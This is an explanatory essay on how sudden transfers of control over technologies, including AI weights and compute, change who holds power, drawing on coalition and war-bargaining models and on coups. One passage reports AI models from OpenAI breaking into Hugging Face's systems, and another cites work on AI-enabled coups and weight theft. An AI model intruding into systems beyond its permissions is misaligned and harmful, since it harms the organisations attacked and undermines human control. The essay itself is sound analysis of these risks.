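# How sudden transfers of control over powerful technologies affect who holds power afterwards

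## What a transfer of control is, and how to tell who gained

Control over a powerful technology sometimes passes from one holder to another within days or months, as when a government takes over the telephone lines in wartime, or a state falls apart and its successors inherit its weapons. Some of these transfers leave more people in control of the technology, and others leave fewer. The same transfer can look like either one depending on what an observer counts, so the terms need defining first.

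A transfer of control is a change in who decides on the use of a technology. A controller is a person or body that can decide on that use or block it. Control broadens when the number of independent controllers rises, or when the smallest group that can decide alone grows. It concentrates when either number falls. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the oversight of AI companies, also treats the power to block as part of control. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome. By that definition, an inspector who can only look and warn does not have control.

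### What can change hands

Title is the legal right to a technology, and custody is physical possession of it. Operational control is the practical ability to make the technology work and to stop others from using it. The technology also depends on inputs, such as fuel, chips or skilled staff, and eventually stops without them. Different people can hold the title, custody, operational control and inputs. For example, a city may own a power station that a contractor runs, on a site that the army guards, with fuel from a mine abroad. The city can sell the station without changing who runs it, guards it or supplies its fuel. A walkout by the contractor's engineers may cut off the power even though the city still owns the station.

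A new holder may therefore receive one of these without the rest. In 1991, for example, Ukraine had Soviet missiles, but their launch codes were in Moscow. Similarly, a government may nationalise its oil fields while foreign companies keep the tankers and refineries. Title and office confer formal power, which is the power that law assigns. Actual power comes from money, organisation, force or being indispensable, and it does not always go to whoever holds formal power.

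Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between technical control, meaning that someone could stop a system, and institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to order the stop. Each is useless without the other, because stopping a system requires both a working way to do it and someone with permission to use it.

Control of inputs is easy to overlook because it leaves every legal right intact. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of AI and human rights in the European Union, gives the example of university researchers, who are legally free to investigate any AI system but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about the most advanced ones without industrial quantities of computing power. Control of an input also takes effect with a delay. If a supplier of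 reactor fuel refuses to sell, the operator can keep the reactor running until its stock runs out.

### Model weights and computing power

In AI, these elements are unusually easy to separate. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Running the model also takes computing power, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and electricity. Control of AI can pass through a transfer of either the weights or the computing power. Someone who receives the weights can run the model if they have enough chips, while someone who receives the chips can train another model or stop the owner from running the existing one.

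Of the two, weights are much easier to move. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights from theft, describes them as the developer's accumulated investment in a compact form that a competitor could run at negligible extra cost. It adds that companies serving customers keep weights on rented chips and in shared data centres as well as on their own machines. A thief would get the model's capabilities without doing the research, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a rival state could erase years of technological disadvantage that way. This is still a forecast. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

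*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), by contrast, argues that computing infrastructure is the more promising point of control, because people need it to retrain and run models wherever the weights came from. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since someone needs the weights to run a model at all and many chips to run it for millions of users at once.

Custody of an AI model lets its holder use it without a provider's permission, which access alone does not. In July 2026, two models from the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models, as TechCentral.ie (2026) reported. Hugging Face wanted AI help in analysing the attack and first tried leading commercial models, which customers reach over the internet. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, a blog post by a vendor of forensic software, says the providers' safety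 filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then got its answers from GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Beijing company Z.ai had published a month earlier. Because Hugging Face had the weights and ran them on its own chips, no provider could block its requests.

Unauthorised access can be as easy to lose as paid access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that users had reached a restricted model by guessing its location. People who use a model on its owner's machines have it only until the owner shuts them out, which gives them much less than having the weights would.

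### Kinds of transfer, and what makes one sudden

Control of a technology changes hands in six main ways. In a seizure, the new holder takes the technology by force or by order of the state, usually getting custody at once, and courts argue about legal title later. In a sale, title passes first, by contract, and custody follows. A succession replaces the people in charge, through an election, a death or the collapse of a state, though the technology itself may not move. A breakup divides one controller into several. A leak gives a copy to people the holder didn't choose. An agreement changes whose consent the users need, for instance when two states allow each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

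How many people control a technology after a transfer depends a great deal on whether the old holder loses what the new one gains. Someone who sells a dam no longer has it, whereas the victim of a leak can still use the leaked design but can no longer deny it to others. The same is true of the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can get around its safeguards. Such a release lets many more people use the technology, and nobody, including the developer, can stop them all.

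A transfer is sudden if it finishes before rivals, courts, legislatures or markets can respond. The cutoff therefore depends on how quickly they can act. Six months is sudden if a parliament would need two years to pass the relevant law, but not for a merger that a regulator must approve in advance.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress would do to society, includes a thought experiment in which the years from 1925 to 2025 pass ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later judged that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The danger comes from unequal speeds, because people and institutions do not think or meet ten times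 faster when technology advances ten times faster. If everything sped up equally, Forethought argues, events would come sooner but end the same way.

A transfer can therefore become sudden without speeding up, if the bodies that should respond to it get slower. It can also become less sudden if somebody has decided on the response beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that stock exchanges do this by automatically halting trade when prices reach a level the exchanges set in calmer times.

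### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the number of independent controllers. The difficulty is deciding which controllers are independent, because two companies that take orders from the same ministry count as one.

Counting holders doesn't show how much each one holds, so competition authorities use the sum of squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Squaring gives large holders extra weight. If shares are fractions of one, the index is also the probability that two units of the technology, picked at random, belong to the same holder. It ranges from near 0, when there are many tiny holders, to 1 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* uses percentages, so its scale runs to 10,000. U.S. authorities generally consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, or 0.18 on the fractional scale.

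The remaining measure is the size of the smallest group that can decide alone. *Quantifying Decentralization*, by Srinivasan and Lee, develops a version of it for digital currencies such as Bitcoin. They list the parts a system cannot do without, find the fewest participants who together hold 51 percent of each part, and take the lowest of these numbers. In their example, a currency depends on 1,000 exchanges, where people trade it, and 10 miners, who process the transactions. Holdings are more unequal among the exchanges, but it would take 57 exchanges to reach 51 percent and only 3 miners, so the system scores 3. The method also counts inputs, so a technology with fifty owners and a single fuel supplier scores 1.

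Suppose three companies own 50, 30 and 20 percent of a country's telephone lines. Each runs its own lines, but a rule for the whole network needs the consent of owners with more than half of the lines. The index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and two companies must agree to make a rule. If the third company's share passes to the first, the index becomes 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the first company can make rules alone. The table also shows two other things that could have happened to the third company's share.

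| What happens to the third company's 20 percent | Controllers | Sum of squared shares | Smallest group with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is (50, 30, 20) | 3 | 0.38 | 2 |
| It passes to the first company (70, 30) | 2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| It passes to the second company (50, 50) | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| It splits among twenty small owners (50, 30, and twenty of 1 each) | 22 | 0.34 | 2 |

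When the first company takes the share, all the measures show greater concentration. The second company keeps its 30 percent but loses influence, because the largest company no longer needs a partner. If the second company takes the share instead, the index still rises, but two owners must still agree, and the second company can now block any rule. Splitting the share among twenty small owners multiplies the number of controllers by seven but changes little else. A government could truthfully claim to have created twenty new owners even if the same companies still made the big decisions.

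The majority test works for technologies whose holders have to act together, but not for those that people can copy whole. Anyone with a complete set of a model's weights and the chips to run them can decide alone, so the measure stays at 1 no matter how many copies circulate. For technologies like this, the number of holders and whether anyone can still stop them are more informative.

All three measures also depend on where the observer draws the boundary. The U.S. Department of Justice defines a market before it calculates shares, and a wider definition gives every firm a smaller share. Such a choice can also matter a lot in measuring computing power for AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, separates who owns the chips from who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle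 owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though another of its posts says about two-thirds. If the higher figure is right, the four largest of the five together own at least 56.8 percent, so no more than four owners are needed for a majority.

Counting who uses the chips, rather than who owns them, gives a different list of names. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic get nearly all their computing power from these five companies, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The chips could therefore change owners and keep the same users. If a few rental contracts ended, the users could change even though the owners stayed the same.

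### Between holders and inside them

One transfer can broaden control at one level and concentrate it at another. For example, a single state might hold all the weapons of some kind and require a committee of five to agree before anyone uses them. If that state breaks into three, each with a share of the weapons and a president who decides alone, the number of states with control rises from one to three, but the number of people who must agree within each state falls from five to one. Whether someone welcomes this change will depend on whether they are more afraid of domination by one state or of a reckless individual.

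A transfer can spread control at one level and concentrate it at another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies develop the most advanced AI in one joint project. More governments would take part than if the work stayed with private companies, but by the paper's own estimate the number of frontier projects would fall "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats concentration between AI projects separately from concentration within them. Even with several rival projects, a few executives or officials inside each might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

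The result can depend entirely on the level at which control is measured. Srinivasan and Lee found Bitcoin mining surprisingly dispersed when they counted miners, but it scored 1 when they counted countries, because a crackdown by the Chinese government would have reached more than 51 percent of it. A claim that control broadened is therefore incomplete without the level, whether states, firms or the people inside them.

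### What famous cases can show

Most evidence about sudden transfers comes from history, which is a biased sample because people remember the transfers that had consequences. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on AI systems far beyond human ability, openly selects cases by their outcome. For each of thirteen feared failures, it looks for past cases in which a similar pattern caused serious harm. This is a fair way to show that a pattern is possible, but it cannot show how common the pattern is, because it leaves out cases where no serious harm followed.

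The distortion can be large. Suppose that 200 sudden transfers took place and 20 of them concentrated power. If historians wrote about 18 of those 20 but only 18 of the other 180, a reader of the histories would find that power became concentrated in half the cases, when the true rate was one in ten.

A well-documented case is still good evidence about how a transfer affects who holds power. Letters, contracts and minutes can establish who controlled access, who had to agree and in what order things happened. One clear exception can also disprove a claim that transfers of some kind always concentrate power. To estimate how often they do, a researcher would first have to list every transfer of that kind, including the ones that led to nothing, and only then look up how each one ended.

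## How a sudden gain in power changes who can rule

Historical records can show who ended up in charge after a transfer of control, but explaining why requires a theory. Acquiring a powerful technology may not bring a proportional gain in influence, because other people respond to the change. A party that becomes much stronger may no longer need its partners, or its partners may decide that they are safer without it.

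*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models which groups can rule together when no court or constitution can enforce promises, as in a dictator's inner circle. Each party has a level of power, which the paper likens to guns, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A coalition with more than half of the total power can permanently exclude everyone else. Each member's payoff then depends on its share of the coalition's power.

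Nothing prevents some of the winners from excluding the rest of the coalition in the same way, and they will often want to, since fewer partners means a larger share for each. The process stops only at a coalition, called the ruling coalition, that contains no smaller group both strong enough to take over and able to last afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that one always exists and that there is only one, unless two different groups have exactly the same power.

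### Why pairs fail and some trios last

If two parties have powers of 3 and 4, the stronger has more than half of the 7 points, so it can exclude the other and keep everything. Any pair fails this way unless its members are equally powerful.

A trio with powers 3, 4 and 5 is stable even though any two members outweigh the third, because any pair that took over would then break up. If the two weaker members excluded the strongest, the one with power 4 would then drop the one with power 3. The weakest member can foresee this, so it refuses to take part. The strongest member cannot find a partner either, because it could drop anyone who joined it. No member is strong enough to act alone, so all three stay. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded from this in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of the model, that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

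When parties are nearly equal, the same logic allows only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Four cannot rule together, because three of them are a majority and can last without the fourth. Groups of five and six also fail, because in each some trio holds more than half of the power. A group of seven lasts because three members are too few to win, while four, five or six would win but then break up.

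Under majority rule, adding or removing one member makes a lasting coalition unstable, however power is distributed. A transfer that creates one more controller therefore gives the others both the ability and a reason to push someone out.

Requiring a larger majority is not a reliable remedy. If the 3, the 4 and the 5 require more than 58 percent of the power to exclude anyone, the 4 cannot exclude the 3 from a pair, because it has only 57.1 percent of the pair's power. That pair can now last. It also has 58.3 percent of the trio's power, just enough to exclude the 5, so the stricter rule shrinks the coalition from three members to two.

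### When more power helps and when it hurts

Suppose three parties with 3, 4 and 5 points of power rule a country together, and the strongest acquires a technology that raises it from 5 to 8. It can now rule alone, because the other two have only 7 points between them. If the technology had raised it only to 6, the three would have continued to rule together, because the other two would still have outweighed it.

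The outcome is different if an outsider brings the technology. A fourth party with a power of 10 is at least twice as strong as any member of the trio, but the trio together has 12 of the 22 points and keeps it out of power. The newcomer might try to split the trio by offering to partner with one or two of its members. They would be unwise to accept, because 10 is more than any two of them have together, and the newcomer could drop them once the third was gone. With three more points, the newcomer would have 13 of 25, more than half, and could rule alone.

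Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which a party loses its place in government by growing stronger. Five parties have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. Several three-party coalitions could win and last. In the model, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares. It consists of the parties with 2, 20 and 21. If the strongest party then rises from 21 to 40, it is too strong to be a safe partner for the other two. The parties with 10, 15 and 20 rule instead, with 45 of the 87 points. At 48, the strongest party would rule alone, because the other four have only 47 between them.

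The strongest party belongs to the ruling coalition if it can win alone or if it is weak enough for its partners to restrain it. For example, among parties with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the top three rule and exclude the weakest, because the two middle parties have a combined power of 11 and can restrain the strongest. If the strongest party's power falls between these two levels, it might do better to give some away, a possibility that Acemoglu and colleagues mention but leave for later work.

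The model holds each party's power fixed while the coalition forms, so it does not describe a party whose power is still rising. But it does suggest why a sudden rise could matter. A party that climbs slowly from 21 to 48 spends time at levels where the others can still combine against it. If a transfer takes it to 48 before the others can meet and agree, it skips those levels.

### Stalin's Politburo and the fate of juntas

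Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. Of the 40 members who joined it between 1919 and 1952, only 12 survived through 1952. The Politburo itself decided on 17 of the 28 deaths.

They imagine a Politburo of five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. This group can last because the four weaker members have 22 points between them, just enough to hold back the strongest. If any of those four dies, the strongest member outweighs the rest and rules alone. If the strongest member dies instead, the three weakest, with 12 points between them, combine against the member with 10. Lavrentiy Beria was in that member's position after Joseph Stalin died in March 1953. He was then the most powerful politician in the country, in charge of both the ministry of internal affairs and the ministry of state security. Within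 four months, his Politburo colleagues had overthrown him, and he was later tried and executed.

This example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody measured the members' power in 1953 and Acemoglu and colleagues chose their numbers knowing the outcome. They also concede that an earlier purge, which followed the Politburo member Zhdanov's death in 1948, could be explained just as well by a contest between two factions.

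Contrary to a common belief, weak institutions are not enough in the coalition model to turn a junta, the small group that often rules after a coup, into one-man rule. *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2008), by the same three economists, cites Gordon Tullock's claim that a junta characteristically shrinks to one man because dictatorships have no strong institutions to regulate how leaders share power or succeed one another. In the model, a lasting coalition can have any number of members except two, as long as each part of it that could seize power would break up later. A junta of three shrinks to one man if he has more power than the other two combined, either from the start or because he later gains control of something they lack. A junta can also become unstable when a member dies, as the imaginary Politburo does.

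### Why speed matters

The coalition model leaves out how people act when they expect power to shift, which research on the causes of war addresses. War is destructive, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is that each side has private information about its strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that is growing stronger cannot commit to honoring it.

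A rising state would like to promise a declining one that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

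Whether this happens depends on how quickly power shifts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) provides a way to calculate it. Suppose two sides bargain over a prize worth 1 in each period. Both value a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war would take everything from then on, but the fighting would destroy 20 percent of the prize, leaving a value of 8.

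If the declining side would win a war today with probability 0.6, war is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to it. From the next period on, its chance of winning will be only 0.2. To keep the peace, the rising side can offer the whole prize of 1 today. It can also promise generous shares later, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than the 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 it could then get by fighting. The declining side can therefore count on at most 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 from the next period on, which is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 today. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 3.24 = 4.24 to the declining side, which is less than the 4.8 it expects from war, so it fights.

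Now suppose the same fall from 0.6 to 0.2 happens in four steps of 0.1. The rising side can hand over the whole prize for four periods before it reaches full strength. It is willing to wait because it would gain less by fighting earlier, at worse odds. The four periods are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 to the declining side. After that, the declining side can still count on 3.6, which is worth 2.36 today because it comes four periods later. In total, it can now get about 5.8 from peace, well above what it would get from war.

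| How the chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | Most that peace can offer the declining side | Value of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one step of 0.4 | 4.24 | 4.80 | War |
| In two steps of 0.2 | 4.82 | 4.80 | Peace is barely possible |
| In four steps of 0.1 | 5.80 | 4.80 | Peace is possible |

Each side's final strength is the same in every row, but the slower shifts leave room for a deal because the rising side has more time to compensate the other side while it still has a reason to.

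Powell's general condition compares the shift in power over one period with what the two sides save by not fighting. In the single-step case, war is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to the rising side today and 6.4 in the next period, or 5.76 after discounting. This gain of 2.56 exceeds the 2 that war would destroy, so bargaining breaks down. The first of the four small steps brings a gain of only 0.4.

More destructive wars therefore take larger shifts in power to set off. If both sides are very patient, a war that would destroy 20 percent of the prize becomes unavoidable when one side's chance of winning moves by more than 0.25 in one step. For a war that would destroy half the prize, the chance would have to move by more than 1, which is impossible.

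Powell shows that two other situations lead to war in the same way. In one, whoever strikes first has much better odds, so a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike. Fearon doubts that this has often been a sufficient cause of war, because even in July 1914 leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack no matter what they agreed. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the range of possible deals and make other problems harder to solve. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states that see a rival close to developing AI far beyond human ability.

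The other situation arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as with the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever gives it up has less to bargain with next time. This can lead to war if a single piece, such as a mountain pass, greatly changes the balance of power, but it need not if the concession comes in small pieces that each change it only a little. Similarly, the holder of a technology may be willing to give it up in stages, such as a few sites or machines at a time, but resist a transfer in which most of the power comes from one item, such as a launch code.

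How often power shifts fast enough is less clear. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts caused by economic growth "exceedingly rare". Growth normally takes years to change the balance between states, but a seized arsenal or a stolen design might change it in weeks. The sides could also bargain over the cause of the shift before it happens. For example, they could agree that neither will deploy a new weapon, though they would need a way to enforce that agreement.

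In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example above, war solves it because the winner takes everything, but real wars often end in a settlement between two surviving sides, who still need a reason to trust each other. They therefore model war as a series of battles with opportunities to negotiate throughout. Their criticism concerns how wars end, so the theory's explanation of why wars start still holds, at least where a declining side can expect a quick and complete victory.

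### What happened after coups

A coup suddenly transfers control over a state's army, police and ministries. In a paper on the economic effects of coups, Meyersson counts 232 successful ones in 94 states since 1950, about a quarter of which overthrew democratically elected governments.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) introduces a dataset of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 to study what follows the end of a dictatorship. In the dataset, a regime survives the fall of its dictator if someone from the same ruling group takes over. If the whole group loses power, the regime ends, and either elected leaders or a different group of autocrats may replace it. The data record how each regime lost power, how much violence accompanied the change, and what replaced it.

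About half of the regime changes led from one autocracy to another. The other half did not necessarily lead to democracy, because the data also have categories for foreign occupation, warlords and provisional governments, according to the QoG Institute, a source of political data. The figure also excludes coups that replaced the dictator but left his group in power.

Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), a post on a researchers' blog, groups countries into broad categories by their Polity scores, which run from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic. In 41 percent of 227 successful coups, the country was in the same category two years later, which was the most common outcome.

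Researchers disagree about whether coups against dictators make democracy more likely. In *Coup d'État or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2014), Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell found that they do. A coup can remove a dictator when no election would, and since the end of the Cold War, foreign governments have put more pressure on coup leaders to hold elections.

Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues (2016) are sceptical that coups promote democracy. Their paper, *Are coups good for democracy?*, sorts coups against dictatorships by whether the old regime survived, a new dictatorship replaced it or democracy followed, and compares the Cold War with the years since. In a summary of the results for general readers, Wright, Geddes and colleagues write that coups occasionally lead to democracy but more often to new dictatorships and more human rights violations. One of their examples is Guinea, where the army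 took power in 2008 and security forces killed scores of people at protests against the new government in September 2009.

Part of the disagreement comes from a choice of statistical method. Countries differ in many ways that affect their chances of becoming democratic, such as wealth or history. To keep these differences from distorting the result, researchers compare each unit only with itself at other times, a technique known as fixed effects. The unit can be a country, with all of its dictatorships in one comparison, or a single dictatorship. A reanalysis by Michael Miller (2016), which used the country as the unit, gave results more favourable to coups. Derpanopoulos and colleagues replied that they had already reported those findings in the appendix to their original article, and that each method has strengths and weaknesses. A finding that depends on this choice is too fragile to support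 the claim that coups generally bring democracy, though some coups may do so.

Foreign support can also affect who can rule. When the Egyptian army overthrew the elected president in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered an immediate $12 billion aid package, according to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2016). The post argues that such backing makes it much easier for coup leaders to resist pressure for democracy. In the coalition model, a foreign patron can give a party enough additional power to cross a threshold.

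Evidence on failed coups bears more directly on the model, which concerns the balance within the ruling group. Timoneda and co-authors studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They argue that a failed coup gives a leader a brief opportunity to gather power quickly at the expense of the ruling coalition. They found that failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, where the threat came from outside the regime, did not have the same effect. The difference fits the coalition model, in which a balance among partners can collapse when one of them drops out. A failed coup typically ends the careers of some insiders, while an outsider's failed assassination attempt leaves the group unchanged. The finding also fits a simpler explanation, that the leader learns from a failed coup whom to distrust.

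None of these studies measures how much power each member of a ruling group had before the event, so none can test the model's thresholds directly. Categories such as autocracy and democracy are also too coarse to test them. If a junta of seven shrinks to one man, the country counts as an autocracy before and after, even though the smallest group that can decide alone has changed.

### What the models leave out

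Both models assume that nobody can make a binding promise. In the numerical example, a treaty that guaranteed the declining side half of the prize in every period would be worth 5 to each side. The declining side expects 4.8 from war and the rising side expects 3.2, so both would do better under the treaty. An institution strong enough to enforce the treaty would therefore prevent the war, however suddenly power shifted.

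Dictators do make lasting deals, and Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) examine how in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*. They distinguish between sharing the spoils and sharing power. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the citizens cannot enforce the arrangement. A deal shares power only if it is hard for the ruler to go back on. Institutions can make it hard by giving other groups a regular say over policy, which the ruler then has to make an effort to take away. But weak institutions cannot protect such a deal, and strong ones may lead to further concessions the ruler never intended.

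Where institutions are too weak to enforce a peace agreement, rebels who keep their weapons can defend what it gave them. But they can also use those weapons to overthrow the government, so a ruler may refuse to share power in this way. Similarly, a partner who receives custody of part of a powerful technology is harder to cheat but more dangerous to whoever shared it.

The coalition model also assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. A trio with 12 points can safely exclude a newcomer with 10 but not one with 13, and it may not know which it is facing. Asking won't help, because a newcomer with 10 has a reason to claim 13. Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia to show how hard it can be to reveal one's strength. Before the war, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance if it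 attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and a clearer idea of how good their army was. They could not just tell the Russians, who would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining their plans would have made the plans less likely to work. A new technology creates the same difficulty if a convincing demonstration would reveal how it works.

More information does not always bring peace, though. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning the truth should have made an agreement easier.

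Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Their model does not cover repeated rounds with new shocks, and excluded parties have no further influence in it, whereas in other models a displaced elite can use its money and organisation to win back power. The model also treats power as something a party simply has, but a general's power depends on soldiers who may stop obeying him, at least until AI systems can replace them.

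Neither model includes copying, but adding it to the coalition model can restore a balance. The party that rose from 5 to 8 rules alone because the other two, with powers of 3 and 4, total only 7. If the party with a power of 4 also gains three points by copying the technology, the powers become 3, 7 and 8. The strongest party again has less power than the other two combined, so the three-party coalition can last. The copying must happen before the strongest party excludes the others, because excluded parties cannot return in the model.

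For the same reason, copying can make the first holder more likely to fight. In the earlier example of a prize worth 1 a period, suppose a new technology gives one side a 0.8 chance of winning a war today, but its rival will have a copy by the next period, which will cut that chance to 0.4. War now is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to the holder. If the holder waits, the rival could get 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 by fighting in the next period, which leaves the holder at most 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 from then on. Peace today is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.68, so the holder does better by attacking before the copy is ready.

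## How former controllers keep or regain control

People who lose control of a state or a company sometimes get it back, unlike the excluded parties in the coalition model. This is possible because a law or a vote can remove them from office without taking away their money, skills or allies.

In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (working paper 2006, journal article 2008), Acemoglu and Robinson try to explain why political institutions often change while economic ones stay much the same. Bolivia, for example, had 11 constitutions in the 19th century but didn't abolish its last official form of forced labour until 1952.

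### How an elite can cancel a reform

Their model has two groups, a landowning elite and the citizens who work for it. In each period the groups compete for control, and the stronger group decides whether workers earn a competitive wage or a lower, repressed wage, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. A group's strength is the sum of its formal and actual power.

Democracy gives citizens more formal power, but landowners can respond by spending more to gain actual power, for instance by lobbying, bribing politicians or hiring paramilitaries. Landowners can also organise more easily than citizens because they are few and already established.

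A simple example with invented numbers shows how this response can cancel a reform. Low wages are worth 100 to the landowners, and each point of actual power costs them 10. Their chance of winning depends on their lead, which is their points minus the citizens' points.

| Landowners' lead | Chance of winning | What the last point adds to their expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – |
| 1 | 60% | 20 |
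| 2 | 72% | 12 |
| 3 | 80% | 8 |

In a dictatorship, the landowners start level with the citizens. They buy two points but not a third, which would cost 10 and add only 8. Their chance of winning is then 72 percent.

A move to democracy then gives the citizens three points. If the landowners spend nothing, their chance of winning drops to 5 percent and their expected gain is only 5. If they buy five points for 50, they regain their lead of two and a 72 percent chance of winning. That leaves them an expected gain of 22, so they buy the points. The reform has cost the landowners an extra 30, but the citizens are no more likely to get competitive wages than before. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

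Democracy can even make the elite more likely to win. Suppose the groups will compete again, under institutions that today's winner chooses. If the landowners win today, they can also avoid the extra 30 that democracy would cost them next time, so winning is now worth 130. A third point of lead then adds 10.4 to their expected gain, which is enough to justify paying for it, and their chance of winning rises to 80 percent.

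This works only if the advantage democracy gives the citizens is small enough. If democracy gave them ten points instead of three, the landowners would have to spend 120 to regain a lead of two. That is more than low wages are worth to them, so they would give up. In the full model, too, a sufficiently strong democracy can become permanent.

### Partial offset, and what breaks it

Acemoglu and Robinson expect the elite to undo only part of a reform, except in a special case where they offset it fully. One reason is that a democracy may limit the use of actual power, for example by prosecuting bribery. If this raises the price of a point from 10 to 13, the landowners stop at a lead of one point and win 60 percent of the time instead of 72 percent.

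A democratic government may also have made economic changes that are hard to reverse quickly. With either obstacle, the country can still switch between democracy and dictatorship, but a dictatorship is more likely after another dictatorship than after a democracy.

In another version, the elite finds it harder to abolish elections than to influence economic policy. Democracy may then last a long time while the landowners keep the labour laws they want, which Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. In this version, low wages are more likely under democracy than under dictatorship.

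Besides limiting what the elite can do with its actual power, a reform can reduce what the elite gains from control. If new factories compete with the landowners for workers, low wages might be worth only 40 to the landowners instead of 100. Even the most valuable point in the table would then add only 8, so they would buy none.

Acemoglu and Robinson expect the elite to offset a reform only if the reform leaves the political structure, the elite's identity and its source of income largely intact. Nationalising a telephone company but keeping its managers and suppliers meets this condition better than replacing them.

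### Families after war and revolution

The Civil War ended slavery in the American South, but large plantations and low wages persisted there until the middle of the 20th century. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, white elites preserved this system by using violence, taking the vote away from Black citizens and making it hard for workers to move in search of better pay.

Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied what happened to the slaveholding families in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021). They linked census records across generations and compared white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. This comparison separates the effect of emancipation from the general damage of the war, which hurt other rich families too.

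By 1870, the households that had owned more slaves were substantially poorer than the others. Their sons almost closed the gap by 1900, and their grandsons closed it by 1940. Ager and colleagues think marriages and connections with other elite families may have helped, and found less evidence that inherited skills or a talent for business helped.

China's Communist government took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 it discriminated against their children. Alberto Alesina and four co-authors studied the results in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), using archival records and modern household surveys that identify people whose grandparents had belonged to the old elite.

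The revolutions made people more equal for a time, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about a sixth more than other people of their generation and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues attribute these advantages to knowledge and values that families passed on, and to family networks that survived the revolutions.

In both countries, the elite lost much of its wealth as well as its formal power, which should have made the loss of power hard to offset. The results suggest that family ties and education can survive the loss of property. But neither study measured who made political decisions, and a family can be better off than its neighbours without regaining control. In China, the old landlords didn't get their estates back, and the Communist Party still rules.

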